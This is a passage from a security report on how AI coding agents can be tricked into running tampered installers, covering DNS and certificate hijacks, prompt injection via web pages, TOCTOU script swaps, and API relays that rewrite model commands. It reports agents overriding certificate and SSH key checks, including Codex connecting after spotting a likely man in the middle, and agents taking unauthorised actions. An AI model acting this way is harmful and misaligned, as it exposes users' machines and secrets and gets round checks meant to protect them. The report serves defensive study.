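| 15 June 2026 | 4 | 3 |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | 4 |

Since March 2026, the remote locations that agree must also lie in at least two of the five internet registry regions, which roughly follow the continents. In *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC*, a discussion that Bonjean (2026) opened, Birge-Lee said that the physical location of equipment affects routing far more than which registry allocated its addresses. The locations also can't share stored DNS answers, because an attacker could then fool them all by planting one false answer.

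Google reports that this method has worked against real BGP hijacks that researchers carried out under ethical safeguards. It is weaker against an attacker close to the publisher. Someone who controls the only router in front of example.org's server can intercept requests from every location. Cimaszewski and colleagues therefore describe the improvement as heuristic, meaning it makes attacks harder but does not rule them out.

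Checking a domain from several locations might not have stopped the KLAYswap attack. The ballot cites that attack as a motive, but also explains that the method targets hijacks in which the false route covers the same address block as the real one. The Internet Society's routing data shows that the KLAYswap attackers announced smaller blocks, which routers prefer, so most or all of a certificate authority's locations might have followed the false route. A signed statement of which network may announce Kakao's addresses would have been a better defence, but neither Kakao's network nor its hosting company had published one.

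### When every location sees the same false record

Having a certificate authority check a domain from more locations does not protect against a registrar hijack. The attacker changes the domain's official records, so the authority gets the same false answer from every location.

In a similar but larger attack in September 2026, attackers compromised the registries for .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). A registry runs a whole top-level domain, so every name under these three was at risk. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) says the attackers changed DNS records and obtained certificates for several Google domains and for other organisations. Google had no reason to think the certificate authorities had done anything wrong.

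The news site iTnews compared public certificate records with Chrome's blocklist and found 32 such certificates, issued between 22 and 27 September. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* says that nobody has independently reproduced the count. In each incident, most of the certificates were issued within about 90 minutes. Some came from Let's Encrypt, which had by then been checking domain control from several network locations for more than six years.

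DNSSEC can help if the attacker controls the records but not the key that signs them. Since 15 March 2026, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* have required certificate authorities to check DNSSEC signatures during domain validation. A month later, attackers changed the name servers of eth.limo, a cryptocurrency service. Birge-Lee (2026), in *Work at the CA/Browser Forum (DNSSEC Ballot SC-085v2) Directly Mitigating an Attack*, reports that resolvers that checked DNSSEC rejected the attackers' records, and that eth.limo found no fraudulent certificates. Birge-Lee, who wrote the original draft of the rule, thinks the rule probably prevented them but says it is hard to be certain.

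In that incident, the resolvers had kept a copy of the registry's record identifying eth.limo's real signing key. An attacker who controls the registrar account or the registry can often change that record too, and may succeed once the stored copies expire. Most domains don't have even this protection, since only a small fraction use DNSSEC, according to Cimaszewski and colleagues.

### CAA records and public logs

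A domain owner can publish a CAA record, a DNS entry that lists which authorities may issue certificates for the domain. All authorities have had to check these records since September 2017. If Kakao's record had listed only a different authority, ZeroSSL should have refused the attackers' request, unless the hijack had also captured Kakao's DNS traffic.

The attackers could then have applied to the authority the record named. A newer form of the record can prevent this by also specifying the owner's account with that authority, so that requests from any other account fail. Support is uneven, but it becomes compulsory for all authorities on 15 March 2027. The newer form seems well worth setting up for a publisher whose installer runs on thousands of machines, ideally with DNSSEC so that an attacker can't forge the record in transit.

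A CAA record doesn't stop someone who controls the DNS records, because they can delete or rewrite it. But Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates*, reports that Google advises restoring a strict record as soon as the hijack is over. Certificate authorities may reuse a successful validation, currently for up to 200 days, so without a strict record, an attacker who controlled the domain for an hour may be able to get new certificates long after losing it. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and to 10 days in March 2029.

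The attacker's certificate also remains usable after the owner recovers the domain. The attacker then needs another way to redirect traffic, but redirecting it on one local network can be enough. For example, someone on the café Wi-Fi with a valid certificate for example.org could replace `install.sh` over HTTPS. Certificates issued today can last up to 200 days, and this limit falls to 47 days in 2029.

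A publisher that monitors public certificate logs can often discover a fraudulent certificate for its domain quickly. Chrome and Safari reject certificates that don't appear in these logs, as APNIC's *Web PKI* (2024) explains, so authorities have a strong reason to log what they issue. Google used the logs to identify other organisations affected by the registry hijacks.

If the publisher spots the certificate in the logs only after an agent has run the malicious script, it is too late to prevent that installation. The publisher can still warn users about downloads from that period.

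Command-line tools also benefit less than browsers from the response to such attacks. Google blocked the fraudulent certificates in Chrome and worked with the authorities to revoke them, which means declaring them invalid before they expire. Curl doesn't use Chrome's blocklist or require certificates to appear in the public logs, and on Linux it doesn't check for revocation unless the user configures it to. Curl could therefore complete an agent's download using a certificate that Chrome would reject.

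### Company proxies and containers

Many companies decrypt their employees' web traffic to scan it for malware and leaked data. They send it through a proxy that uses the same technique as a man-in-the-middle attack, but with the consent of the laptop's owner. When an employee's laptop requests example.org, the proxy connects to the site and creates its own certificate for example.org to show to the laptop. The proxy signs this certificate with the company's root certificate, which the IT department has added to the laptop's list of trusted authorities.

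A container on that laptop usually has its own list of authorities, which comes with its image. The company's root isn't on that list, but the container's traffic still goes through the proxy, so every HTTPS download fails with an unknown-issuer error. Some small images have no list, and some programming languages use their own list even when the system's is correct. Stenberg gives both interception and a missing or outdated list as reasons verification fails.

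The right solution is to add the company's root certificate to the container image and, where necessary, to the settings of individual tools. Turning verification off is often quicker, and curl's `-k` option does this for a single command. That removes the error, but it also removes the protection against a real attacker, whose certificate would have caused much the same message. Agents sometimes turn verification off themselves.

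A decrypting proxy also has to check the real site's identity, because the download tool receives only the proxy's certificate and can't check whether the proxy connected to example.org or to an attacker. If the proxy doesn't verify the certificate it receives, a redirected file reaches the agent over a connection that looks valid.

### Software that skips the check

A proxy can fail to verify certificates, as a vulnerability in Coder's AI Bridge Proxy shows. Coder makes software that companies use to host development environments, and the proxy passes requests from AI tools to a company's Coder server. OSV's *Coder's AI Bridge Proxy skips TLS certificate verification in default configuration* (2026) reports that, by default, the proxy accepted any certificate on its connection to that server. It verified certificates properly only if an administrator had configured a further proxy in between.

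The flaw, CVE-2026-55436, has a severity score of 7.4 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55436* (2026) lists the affected versions as 2.30.0 up to 2.32.7, 2.33.0 up to 2.33.8, and 2.34.0 up to 2.34.2. The second version in each range contains the fix and is not affected. Releases before 2.30.0 didn't include the proxy.

An attacker could exploit the flaw only by getting between the proxy and the Coder server, for example through false DNS answers or forged messages on the local network. If both programs ran on the same machine and communicated internally, there was effectively no exposure. Otherwise, an attacker could read login tokens, users' API keys for model providers, and all messages between users and models. Anthropic's security team was among those who reported the problem. The fix makes the proxy verify certificates in all configurations.

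The same mistake is common in ordinary code. On 10 February 2025, Stenberg searched GitHub for the setting that turns off certificate verification in libcurl, the library behind curl. One spelling of the setting appeared in about 140,000 repositories, and another had 153,000 further matches. These figures are rough, because some of the programs turn verification off only under certain conditions, and others may pin a specific certificate instead, which can be safe. The search also missed code that uses different names for the setting. After a quick look through the results, Stenberg concluded that many were genuine mistakes, mostly due to carelessness.

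Some of this confusion used to come from libcurl. Its setting for checking the name in a certificate took a number, and the correct value was 2. A programmer who wrote 1, thinking it meant "on", got a mode that printed a warning and connected anyway. Libcurl stopped accepting 1 in December 2012, and since 2019 it has treated 1 and 2 the same way. But developers still turn the checks off on purpose, and Stenberg found security advisories from 2024 for this type of error in Google's Nest devices, the document library TCPDF and the office suite Collabora Online.

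These counts cover programs that use the library, not how often people or agents run curl with `-k`. They still matter for an agent's downloads because installers often fetch more files. The agent's curl command may verify example.org's certificate correctly and receive the genuine `install.sh`. But if that script then downloads its main program without checking certificates, an attacker can replace that program.

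## What do agents do when a certificate or server key is wrong?

Curl, git and SSH all refuse to connect when a server fails to prove its identity. Each has an option to connect anyway, which an agent can use if it can run shell commands. In March 2026 Nico Nußer, a penetration tester at the German company HvS Consulting, showed OpenAI's Codex doing this with all three tools.

### Three tests on Codex

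Nußer ran Codex with approvals off and diverted all its traffic except requests to OpenAI. The receiving server had a self-signed certificate, which no certificate authority vouches for, so HTTPS requests caused errors. Nußer says a person who kept seeing such warnings would probably tell the IT department.

In the first test, Codex looked for a weather forecast and got a page of network setup instructions. It followed them by downloading a script with curl's `-k` option, which skips the certificate check, and piping it into bash. The script gave Nußer a command line on the machine. It also ended the redirection, so Codex could reach the real web again and finish its task.

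This test is weaker evidence than the other two of how Codex itself responds to a certificate error, because a hostile page told Codex what to do. The page may have worked partly because it looked like ordinary documentation. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study in which strong defences stopped every attack that gave a coding agent an explicit instruction, but the same payload got through 11.6–33.5% of the time when it was hidden in documentation.

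In the second test, the fake GitHub server offered Codex a backdoored copy of the repository it was trying to clone. Codex correctly concluded that the self-signed certificate came from a man in the middle, but it then retried with git's certificate check turned off. It didn't check the cloned files for changes, and it ran the malicious script or built it into the project.

The third test used SSH, which developers use to log in to remote machines. SSH usually works without certificate authorities. The first time a laptop connects to a server, it stores the server's public key, and it refuses later connections if the key has changed. When Nußer's server presented a different key, Codex told SSH to accept any key and to ignore the stored ones. It could have asked the user whether someone had reinstalled the real server.

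Ignoring the stored keys makes the override more dangerous. OpenSSH, the most common SSH program, won't send a password to a server whose key has changed, even if the user has told it to connect anyway. But if it ignores the stored keys, it treats the server as new, and the attacker can collect the password. It also doesn't save the attacker's key, so the user gets no warning when the real server answers again.

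OpenAI reproduced and confirmed the problem. Codex now looks up weather forecasts with OpenAI's own search tool, which doesn't depend on the laptop's DNS or router to find the weather site. According to *Codex CLI Network Security* (2026), in full-access mode this tool fetches live pages instead of using OpenAI's stored copies, so a hostile page on the real web could still reach Codex. Nußer found that Codex still tended to ignore certificate errors when it used curl, even when installing Ollama (a program for running language models locally) with administrator rights.

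Nußer gives no success rates, so Codex may have stopped safely in other attempts. Nußer tested only Codex but expects other agents to behave similarly. The full-access setting also matters, because OpenAI recommends it only for people who want Codex to run without limits. Such settings are common, though, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

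Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these tests on a newer model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a lab agent that switched its downloads to plain HTTP, without being told to, after the lab's own inspection proxy caused certificate errors.

### How often agents take insecure shortcuts

Before Nußer's tests, the most systematic evidence came from Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman (2025), in *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt*. They gave the open-source agent OpenHands 93 software setup tasks, such as installing a project's dependencies or configuring a database, and repeated them with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agent took over 12,000 actions in 455 runs. Fewer than 2% of the actions were insecure, but 21% of the runs contained at least one insecure action.

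Most of the insecure steps exposed passwords or other secrets, for example by writing them into a script. Running downloaded code without verifying it made up 6.5–9.5% of each model's insecure steps. Disabling a protection, such as SSH's key check or a database's login, made up 0–8.8%. That is about 17 unverified downloads and 11 disabled protections across all five models, too few to rank the models on either.

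The true numbers are probably higher, because Kozak and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the insecure steps, and it found only 61% of those in a sample labelled by people, with no false alarms. The sample contained only 18 insecure steps, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 80%. Most of the missed steps were ambiguous cases that might be acceptable in a test environment. They also instructed the detector not to treat debugging or environment setup as a security issue, and to choose "secure" when in doubt. An agent that turns off a certificate check to get past an error could easily look like it is debugging.

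The study had no network attacker, so it didn't measure how agents respond to a forged certificate. It counted piping a genuine installer into bash as insecure, though this is harmless unless someone has replaced the installer. The 21% therefore measures how often agents work carelessly, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

In one example from the study, OpenHands used the same two SSH options as in the Codex test, but it was connecting to an address on its own machine, where an attacker on the network could hardly interfere. Using these options is much more dangerous when connecting to a remote server.

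### Reminders and feedback

Kozak and colleagues also tested whether a warning would make the models choose a safer action. In the feedback condition, the model received the detector's explanation of what was wrong with its planned step and a suggested fix. In the other two, it received a general security reminder, either just before the step or at the start of the run. The reminder covered running remote scripts without an integrity check and disabling SSH key checks.

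Feedback fixed 70.1% of the insecure steps on average across the models, and the reminders fixed about 65%. The table shows how much the models differed.

| Model | Insecure steps found | Fixed with feedback | Fixed with a reminder just before | Fixed with a reminder at the start | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34 | 67.7% | 61.8% | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21 | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
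| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 | 64.3% | 48.6% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62 | 68.4% | 62.3% | 61.7% | 64.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73 | 54.8% | 52.2% | 49.2% | 52.1% |

Feedback can only help with insecure steps that the detector flags. If the detector flags 61% of them and feedback fixes 70% of those, about 43% of all insecure steps get fixed. The researchers used the same imperfect detector to check the corrected steps, so some that passed may still have been insecure. They also tested single steps from finished runs, without letting the agent continue. An agent that gave up an insecure option might have returned to it a few steps later, when the task still wasn't working.

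### Newer agents

Studies from 2026 cover newer agents but don't test certificate errors. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents about 7,500 times on harmless tasks and counted how often an agent did something the user hadn't authorised, such as deleting the only copy of a credentials file during a cleanup. With the same model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, this happened in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code.

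*SNARE* (2026), a similar study with 10,000 runs, found unauthorised actions in 19.5% of them, and that the agent software accounted for more of the variation than the model did. But it ranked OpenHands as the worst of the four agents, with a rate of 42.8% for Sonnet 4.6. The studies may disagree partly because *SNARE* counted any added or deleted file and concentrated on scenarios that had already caused trouble. Neither study settles which software is safest, but both suggest that the model behind Codex might treat a certificate error differently in another company's agent.

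Qu and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether instructions help. In 76 scenarios run in Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6's rate of unauthorised actions rose from 3.9% to 15.8% when they removed a paragraph that spelled out what the user had authorised. In the more varied set of 500 scenarios, spelling out the limits changed the rate by only about three percentage points with two other models. Adding a line such as "never turn off certificate checks" to an agent's instructions takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but these results give little reason to rely on it.

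### Why an agent might override the warning

One explanation is that agents put finishing the task ahead of following the rules. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) tested this with tasks that conflicted with a rule, such as meeting a deadline that required a flight when flying was banned. Under this pressure, GPT-4o went from following 71.1% of the rules to 54.5%, while its task success rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. Stating the rules more prominently didn't help GPT-4o, which then followed 51.1% of them under pressure, and neither did asking it to criticise its own plan first. More prominent rules did help a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, which went from following 32.8% of them to 40.9%.

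These are older models, and none of the tasks involved certificates, but the conflict is similar to the one in a redirected download. Most of the insecure steps that Kozak and colleagues found had a safe alternative that a reminder could point the model towards, such as storing a password somewhere else. An agent that meets a forged certificate has no safe way to get the file, so it can only break the rule or fail the task. Reminders may therefore fall short of 65% against redirection.

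Kozak and colleagues also found that runs with an insecure step succeeded less often with every model, which would fit this explanation. For GPT-4.1, the success rates were 31.2% with an insecure step and 55.3% without. Agents may take shortcuts when they are stuck. Difficult tasks may also take more steps, which gives an agent more chances to do something insecure.

A second explanation is that models learned to turn off certificate verification from public code. Stenberg's searches on daniel.haxx.se show that such code is common, and a model trained on it could learn to use the option as a routine fix. This is plausible but untested. A proper test would compare models that differ only in whether their training data included such code.

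Agents may also turn off certificate checks because a project's developers asked them to in an instruction file. The code checker lintai has a rule for flagging agent instruction files that turn off git's certificate check (described in lintai's *AI markdown*).

The third explanation is that certificate errors are usually harmless. In *Cursor stopped pushing to GitHub and lost all internet access*, a user of the coding agent Cursor reports that every HTTPS request began to fail because the software couldn't load its list of trusted authorities. A developer commenting on Stenberg's post said that turning off verification used to be the norm for the embedded device they worked on, because the device had no list of trusted authorities and the certificates on customers' internal servers were for the servers' public addresses. If most errors have causes like these, an agent that assumes the next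 one is harmless will usually be right.

Nobody has tested that explanation on agents either, and it doesn't fit the git test well, because Codex identified the likely attack and connected anyway. Its written reasoning may not show what caused the decision, but a better understanding of certificate warnings would probably not have stopped it from connecting.

### Training the model or restricting the software

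A vendor can train the model to stop at a certificate error, or build software that refuses to run the insecure command. A trained model can take context into account, for example by accepting a self-signed certificate from a test server on the same laptop but refusing one from GitHub. It could also recognise that a command overrides the check, even if nobody had anticipated that command. But it will sometimes choose wrongly, and an attacker who controls the network can repeat the error until it does.

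Some agents now have a second model check each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code can send risky commands to a classifier, which allows or blocks them. In one of the incidents behind the design, which resembles the Codex tests, a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent retried it with an option that skipped verification.

This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's reasoning or the commands' output. The agent's reasons for treating a certificate error as harmless therefore can't affect the classifier's decision. But the classifier doesn't receive the error either, so it has to flag the `-k` option itself. In Anthropic's tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Codex has a similar feature that sends approval requests to a reviewer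 agent.

Asking a person to approve commands is a weaker safeguard than it seems. An override is easier to spot than an ordinary redirected download because the command contains an option such as `-k`. But in a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands inserted into their approval prompts, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers may have been less careful because the projects weren't their own, but real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

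Anthropic's configuration guide says that an administrator can set deny rules for Claude Code that apply before the classifier and that neither the user nor the model can override. The classifier also has a built-in rule against piping curl into bash, but a user can override it by specifically asking for that exact action. In the `install.sh` example, a developer who pastes in the publisher's command may therefore have authorised it.

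Fixed rules are weak because they match the text of a command. According to the guide, a rule for `git push` misses the same command if the agent puts another option between the two words. A rule against `curl -k` would likewise miss `curl --insecure` and a Python script that turns verification off. It would also miss a switch to plain HTTP, which needs no override. An administrator can add a program that inspects the whole command, but that program can't list every way of skipping a check either.

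It is more reliable to check certificates where the agent can't change the settings. A company can send all of the agent's traffic through a decrypting proxy on another machine, which verifies each site's certificate and refuses plain HTTP. If the agent uses `-k`, it skips the check on the proxy's certificate, but the proxy still rejects a fake GitHub server. This works only if the agent can't bypass the proxy and an attacker can't get between the agent and the proxy. The proxy also has to verify certificates properly, and Coder's proxy didn't do so by default until the fix that OSV describes.

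A list of approved domains, such as the one OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes for the company's own agents, can't replace checking the server's certificate or key, because a redirected request to GitHub still uses GitHub's domain name.

Refusing every connection that has a certificate error will block some legitimate work, especially with test servers and in containers that lack the company's root certificate. Stenberg argues that developers can almost always fix the cause instead of turning off the check, usually with a little more work. An administrator can fix the cause once for everyone and list the few servers that need an exception.

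The model's training still affects what the agent does after a block. When Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the agent receives an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. With a forged certificate, there may be no safer way to get the same file, so a well-trained agent should stop after the first block and tell the user that someone may be intercepting the connection.

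## Does it help if the agent reads the script first?

An agent that reads `install.sh` before running it may catch an obviously malicious script. But if it then runs the command from the README, it downloads the script a second time, and the server can send a different file.

In the running example, the agent downloads `install.sh` and prints it. The script detects the operating system, downloads a program and copies it into place, so the agent judges it safe. The agent then runs the README's command, which opens a new connection and pipes a second download into bash, and nothing checks that this file matches the one the agent read.

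If the agent downloads the script once to read it and again to run it, an attacker who has redirected the traffic can pass the first request to the real server and replace only the second reply, so that the agent runs a different script from the one it read. Over HTTPS, the attacker still needs a valid certificate for example.org or an agent that ignores certificate errors. If the agent reads the script with a tool that runs in its vendor's cloud, an attacker on the café Wi-Fi receives only the second request, because the first comes from the cloud rather than the laptop.

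### An old type of bug

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. In the classic case, a program checks a file on disk and someone swaps the file before the program opens it. Lilienthal and Hong published the first study of this flaw in language-model agents, *Mind the Gap* (2025). They reviewed 66 test tasks by hand and found that 56 involved reading something and later acting as if it hadn't changed. Those tasks involved things like email, calendars and bank accounts, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents download installers twice.

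One of their remedies merged the two tool calls into one, which cut the average gap between check and use from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. This wouldn't help much with `install.sh`, because a server can change its response between two requests however close together they are. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only one other paper on this type of flaw, and it is about agents that use a web browser.

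### Arnica's test on Cursor

The clearest demonstration with an installer is in *Bypassing Cursor Agents Guardrails through a Script Inspection Design Flaw* (2026), by Tal Lavi of the security company Arnica. Lavi gave Cursor's agent a link to a website for an invented security tool and asked it to install the tool. The site's install command piped a download into bash.

The agent, running on Sonnet 4.6, searched the web for the tool, examined the website, and downloaded and read the script. It also downloaded the program that the script would install and tried to work out what that program did. It found nothing wrong, so it ran the published command rather than the copy of the script it already had.

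Lavi's server sent a malicious script to any network address that had requested the installer in the previous five minutes. The script read a GitHub access token from the agent's environment and sent the token's first three characters to Lavi, which proved it could have taken the whole token. Cursor normally hides such secrets when a user asks for them, but the commands it runs can still read them.

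The same trick could have fooled a developer who read the script in a browser and then pasted the command into a terminal, because that would also have made two requests from the same address. A server may not need to count requests. dstreefkerk mentions a 2016 demonstration in which a server used timing to tell whether a download was going straight into a shell. Bash starts running a script before all of it has arrived, and the server can detect the resulting pauses.

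Cursor's weaker Composer 1.5 model ran the install command without reading anything first, so Lavi didn't need the second script. Sonnet 4.6 refused some early versions of the attack, almost entirely because of the website's content. The researcher's shorter account, icantsec's *TOCTOU & Secret Exfiltration in Cursor Agents*, says the agent would refuse unless the website, the program and the harmless script all looked legitimate. Inspection therefore made the attack more work. Lavi doesn't report how often the final version succeeded.

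### Was Cursor right to call it out of scope?

Cursor classified Lavi's report as out of scope because the user had to tell the agent to install software from an untrusted site. This argument is reasonable for the test Lavi ran, because Lavi controlled the website, the script and the program, and could have hidden malicious code in the program instead of swapping the script. No agent can be expected to vet every unknown publisher reliably.

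Lavi replies that real attacks would be less obvious, for example when a compromised repository contains the install instructions. Redirection is a better counterexample, because the user has asked for software from a site they have good reason to trust. It also saves the attacker most of the work Lavi had to do, because the agent's web search finds a real tool with an existing reputation, and the first download can be the publisher's own script. The early refusals depended on the website's content, which the attacker no longer has to fake.

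Trusted publishers, including Cursor, use the same kind of command. In a post on Cursor's forum, *Why doesn't your script verify sha?*, a user shows the company's installer being downloaded and piped into bash. If an agent read that installer and then ran the command, it would download the script again, and the second copy could differ from the one it read.

The registrar and registry hijacks of 2026 show that attackers sometimes get past HTTPS, as this attack requires. Cursor could still argue that the case is rare, but Lavi's suggested remedy, running the copy that the agent has already downloaded, takes almost no effort.

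### Files that the script downloads later

Lavi's remedy would stop the script from changing, but it wouldn't have made that installation safe. The harmless script downloaded the program when it ran, so the saved script would have fetched a new copy that the agent hadn't examined. The script did check the program's hash, but it got the expected value from Lavi's server too, so Lavi could have swapped the program instead of the script.

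The 0DIN demonstration, in which Claude Code gave an attacker a command line on the developer's machine, relied entirely on a later download. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, used a repository with ordinary setup notes and a Python package that would not work until someone initialised it. When Claude Code tried to use the package, it got an error message naming the command to run. It ran that command, which started a shell script in the repository. The script looked up a DNS text record, supposedly to get a configuration value, and executed the contents as a command. The developer's terminal showed only two lines, a message about the initialisation and a message that the environment was ready.

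The line that executed the DNS answer was in the repository in plain text, and a careful reader could have objected to it without knowing what the answer would be. Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner or human reviewer would catch the attack is therefore too strong. They are right that reading the repository can't reveal the payload, because it is stored elsewhere and the attacker can replace it at any time by editing the DNS record. They recommend that agents show users what a setup command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch.

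This attack involved no redirection. But if a well-meaning publisher's script ran text from a DNS record, an attacker on the network could replace that text without defeating HTTPS.

Reading a script also doesn't show the agent what is in other files that the script loads from the same disk. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) describes an attack by Johann Rehberger in which Claude Code unpacked a downloaded archive and then ran code that loaded one of the attacker's files in place of a standard Python module.

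### Why scanners and investigators find nothing

A server that can give two answers to one agent can also give different answers to different people, which is called selective delivery. This undermines any check made on a separate download. A security scanner that requests `install.sh` from its own network may get the genuine script while a developer's agent gets a malicious one. As with CATCHDNS, repeating the download later may not help. Lavi's server, for example, would have sent the harmless version the next day.

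Many scanners never request the second file. The PhantomRaven packages on npm contained only a "Hello World" script and a web address from which npm fetched another package during installation. Koi's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* explains that security scanners didn't follow the address, so they reported that the packages had no dependencies. Koi adds that the server could in theory have sent harmless code to security researchers and malicious code to companies.

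The server's owner later changed the code for everyone. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more of these packages. Soon after they published, one of the servers replaced its 259-line program, which collected email addresses and details of the victim's build systems, with a harmless three-line script. Anyone who investigated an installation after that would have found nothing wrong with the package or the server. The packages' author denied malicious intent and told them the data was meant to show companies they were vulnerable. But criminals use the same method. Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, found malicious agent skills that fetched their payloads through text-sharing sites, so the attackers could update a payload without changing the published skill.

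Selective delivery aimed at AI agents still seems to be rare on well-known websites. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from popular sites as an ordinary browser and again under the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher. The supposed fetcher got the same page on 74% of sites, a refusal on 21% and a different page on 5%. Refusals and altered pages often changed agents' answers. After checking the suspicious passages by hand, the researchers found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text they withheld from browsers. This survey of web pages could easily miss an attacker who replaces one installer for a few victims.

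The best way to investigate selective delivery is to examine the file the victim received. In 2021 an attacker altered a script that customers of Codecov, a software testing company, downloaded and ran in their build systems. Duo's *Popular Codecov Bash Uploader Tool Compromised* (2021) reports that the changes appeared intermittently from 31 January, and according to dstreefkerk the attacker restored the original during audits. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) reports that a customer discovered the attack on 1 April, when it found that the hash of its copy differed from the one published on GitHub. If the customer had piped the script straight into bash, it would have had no copy to check.

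### Running the copy that the agent read

A safer procedure for `install.sh` uses a single download:

1. The agent downloads the script to a new file and stops if the download tool reports an error.
2. It records the file's SHA-256 hash.
3. It reads the whole file and decides whether to continue.
4. It computes the hash again and, if the value is the same, runs that local file.

This guarantees that bash runs the same bytes the agent read, as long as nothing on the host changes the file between the last hash and the run. An attacker on the network can't change a file that is already on disk. Saving the script first also keeps bash from running only part of it if the connection drops, a smaller problem that dstreefkerk mentions.

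The procedure doesn't show that the publisher wrote the file. If an attacker supplied the script, the two hashes will still match because both were computed from the attacker's file. To detect this, the agent needs an expected hash from a source the attacker doesn't control. The procedure also doesn't cover files that the script downloads when it runs. The agent could fetch those files in advance and change the script to use the local copies, but they are often compiled programs, which are much harder to inspect than a shell script.

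Without a trustworthy hash, safety depends on whether the agent recognises malicious code. The attacker has to send a script that looks harmless, which is harder than swapping in a malicious one after the inspection, but agents do miss such scripts. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a test from mid-2026 in which Claude Code and Codex reviewed a software library containing a malicious program disguised as a security checker. Both agents inspected the program and the script that launched it, judged them safe and ran them. In some runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match the source code supplied with it but ran it anyway.

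Specialised scanners have similar trouble. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that one scanner missed malicious code placed after 100,000 blank lines because it had cut the file short. An agent can make the same mistake if its software shortens long output. It then judges the script by only the part it has read, even though the hash covers the whole file.

An administrator can partly enforce the safer procedure. Monperrus wrote a check for Claude Code that blocks any command piping a download directly into a shell, so the agent has to save the script first. The check blocked all five variants in a small test. But the agent can still print one download, then save and run another, so it may not run the copy it read. The check also examines only the agent's own commands, so it would have allowed the setup command in the 0DIN demonstration.

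A stricter version would have the agent software download the script, record its hash, give the model that file to read, and refuse to run any script whose hash it hadn't recorded. A command copied from a README could then no longer download and run a version the model hadn't read. Anything the script itself downloads would still need separate checks.

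## Can the model's own replies be changed on the way?

The model's replies can be changed if the traffic between the agent and the model provider passes through a service that can decrypt it. When an agent installs software, it receives both the file and the model's reply, which contains the command to run, over the network. An attacker who redirects the download replaces the file that a correct command fetches, while an attacker who can change the reply can replace the command itself.

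Suppose the model's reply contains a tool call that downloads `install.sh` from `https://example.org`, and an attacker changes the URL to one on their own domain before the reply reaches the laptop. The agent software runs the altered command. The DNS answer is correct and the attacker has a valid certificate for their own domain, so curl reports no error.

Changing the model's replies in transit is hard when an agent connects directly to its provider, because the attacker needs a fraudulent certificate for the provider's domain or agent software that ignores certificate errors. But many developers send their agents' traffic through an API relay (many papers call it an API router), a service that passes requests between an agent and one or more model providers.

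### How a relay can rewrite a command

To use a relay, a developer enters its web address in the agent's settings in place of the provider's. The agent then makes its TLS connection to the relay. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the relay decrypts the request and sends it to the provider over a second TLS connection. The reply comes back the same way. TLS protects both connections from outsiders, but the relay can read everything, including prompts, tool calls and any passwords they contain. It can also change any of this, and the agent can't compare what it receives with what the provider sent.

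People use relays because one key can give access to many models, the relay can switch providers when one fails, and some relays are cheap or work in countries where a provider doesn't sell. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large relay. A custom address made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those accepted one or let users supply their own credentials. This count doesn't measure how many people use an outside relay.

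A request may also pass through several relays in a row. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a developer who buys model access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller uses a larger aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, which contacts the company running the model. The developer has configured only the reseller, but any of the three relays can alter the reply.

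*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) is the main study of such attacks. It describes one rewrite that replaces an installer's address, as in the example above. Another changes a package name, so that `pip install requests` becomes `pip install reqeusts` and installs a package the attacker has registered. The altered command still downloads from the official registry, so a list of approved domains doesn't stop it.

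A relay can also defeat the check of reading a script before running it. The agent software sends the script's text to the model through the relay, which could pass on a harmless version or change the model's verdict. Saving the script and running that copy wouldn't help, because the model may have read a different version.

Some rewrites plant a flaw in the user's code without any download. In a test on Claude Code, Luo and colleagues' relay changed one line of a bug fix for Django, a framework for building websites. The changed line no longer made text from users safe to display, so attackers could put scripts into the page. Claude Code applied the change, all the project's tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix.

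### Relays that users choose and addresses that attackers change

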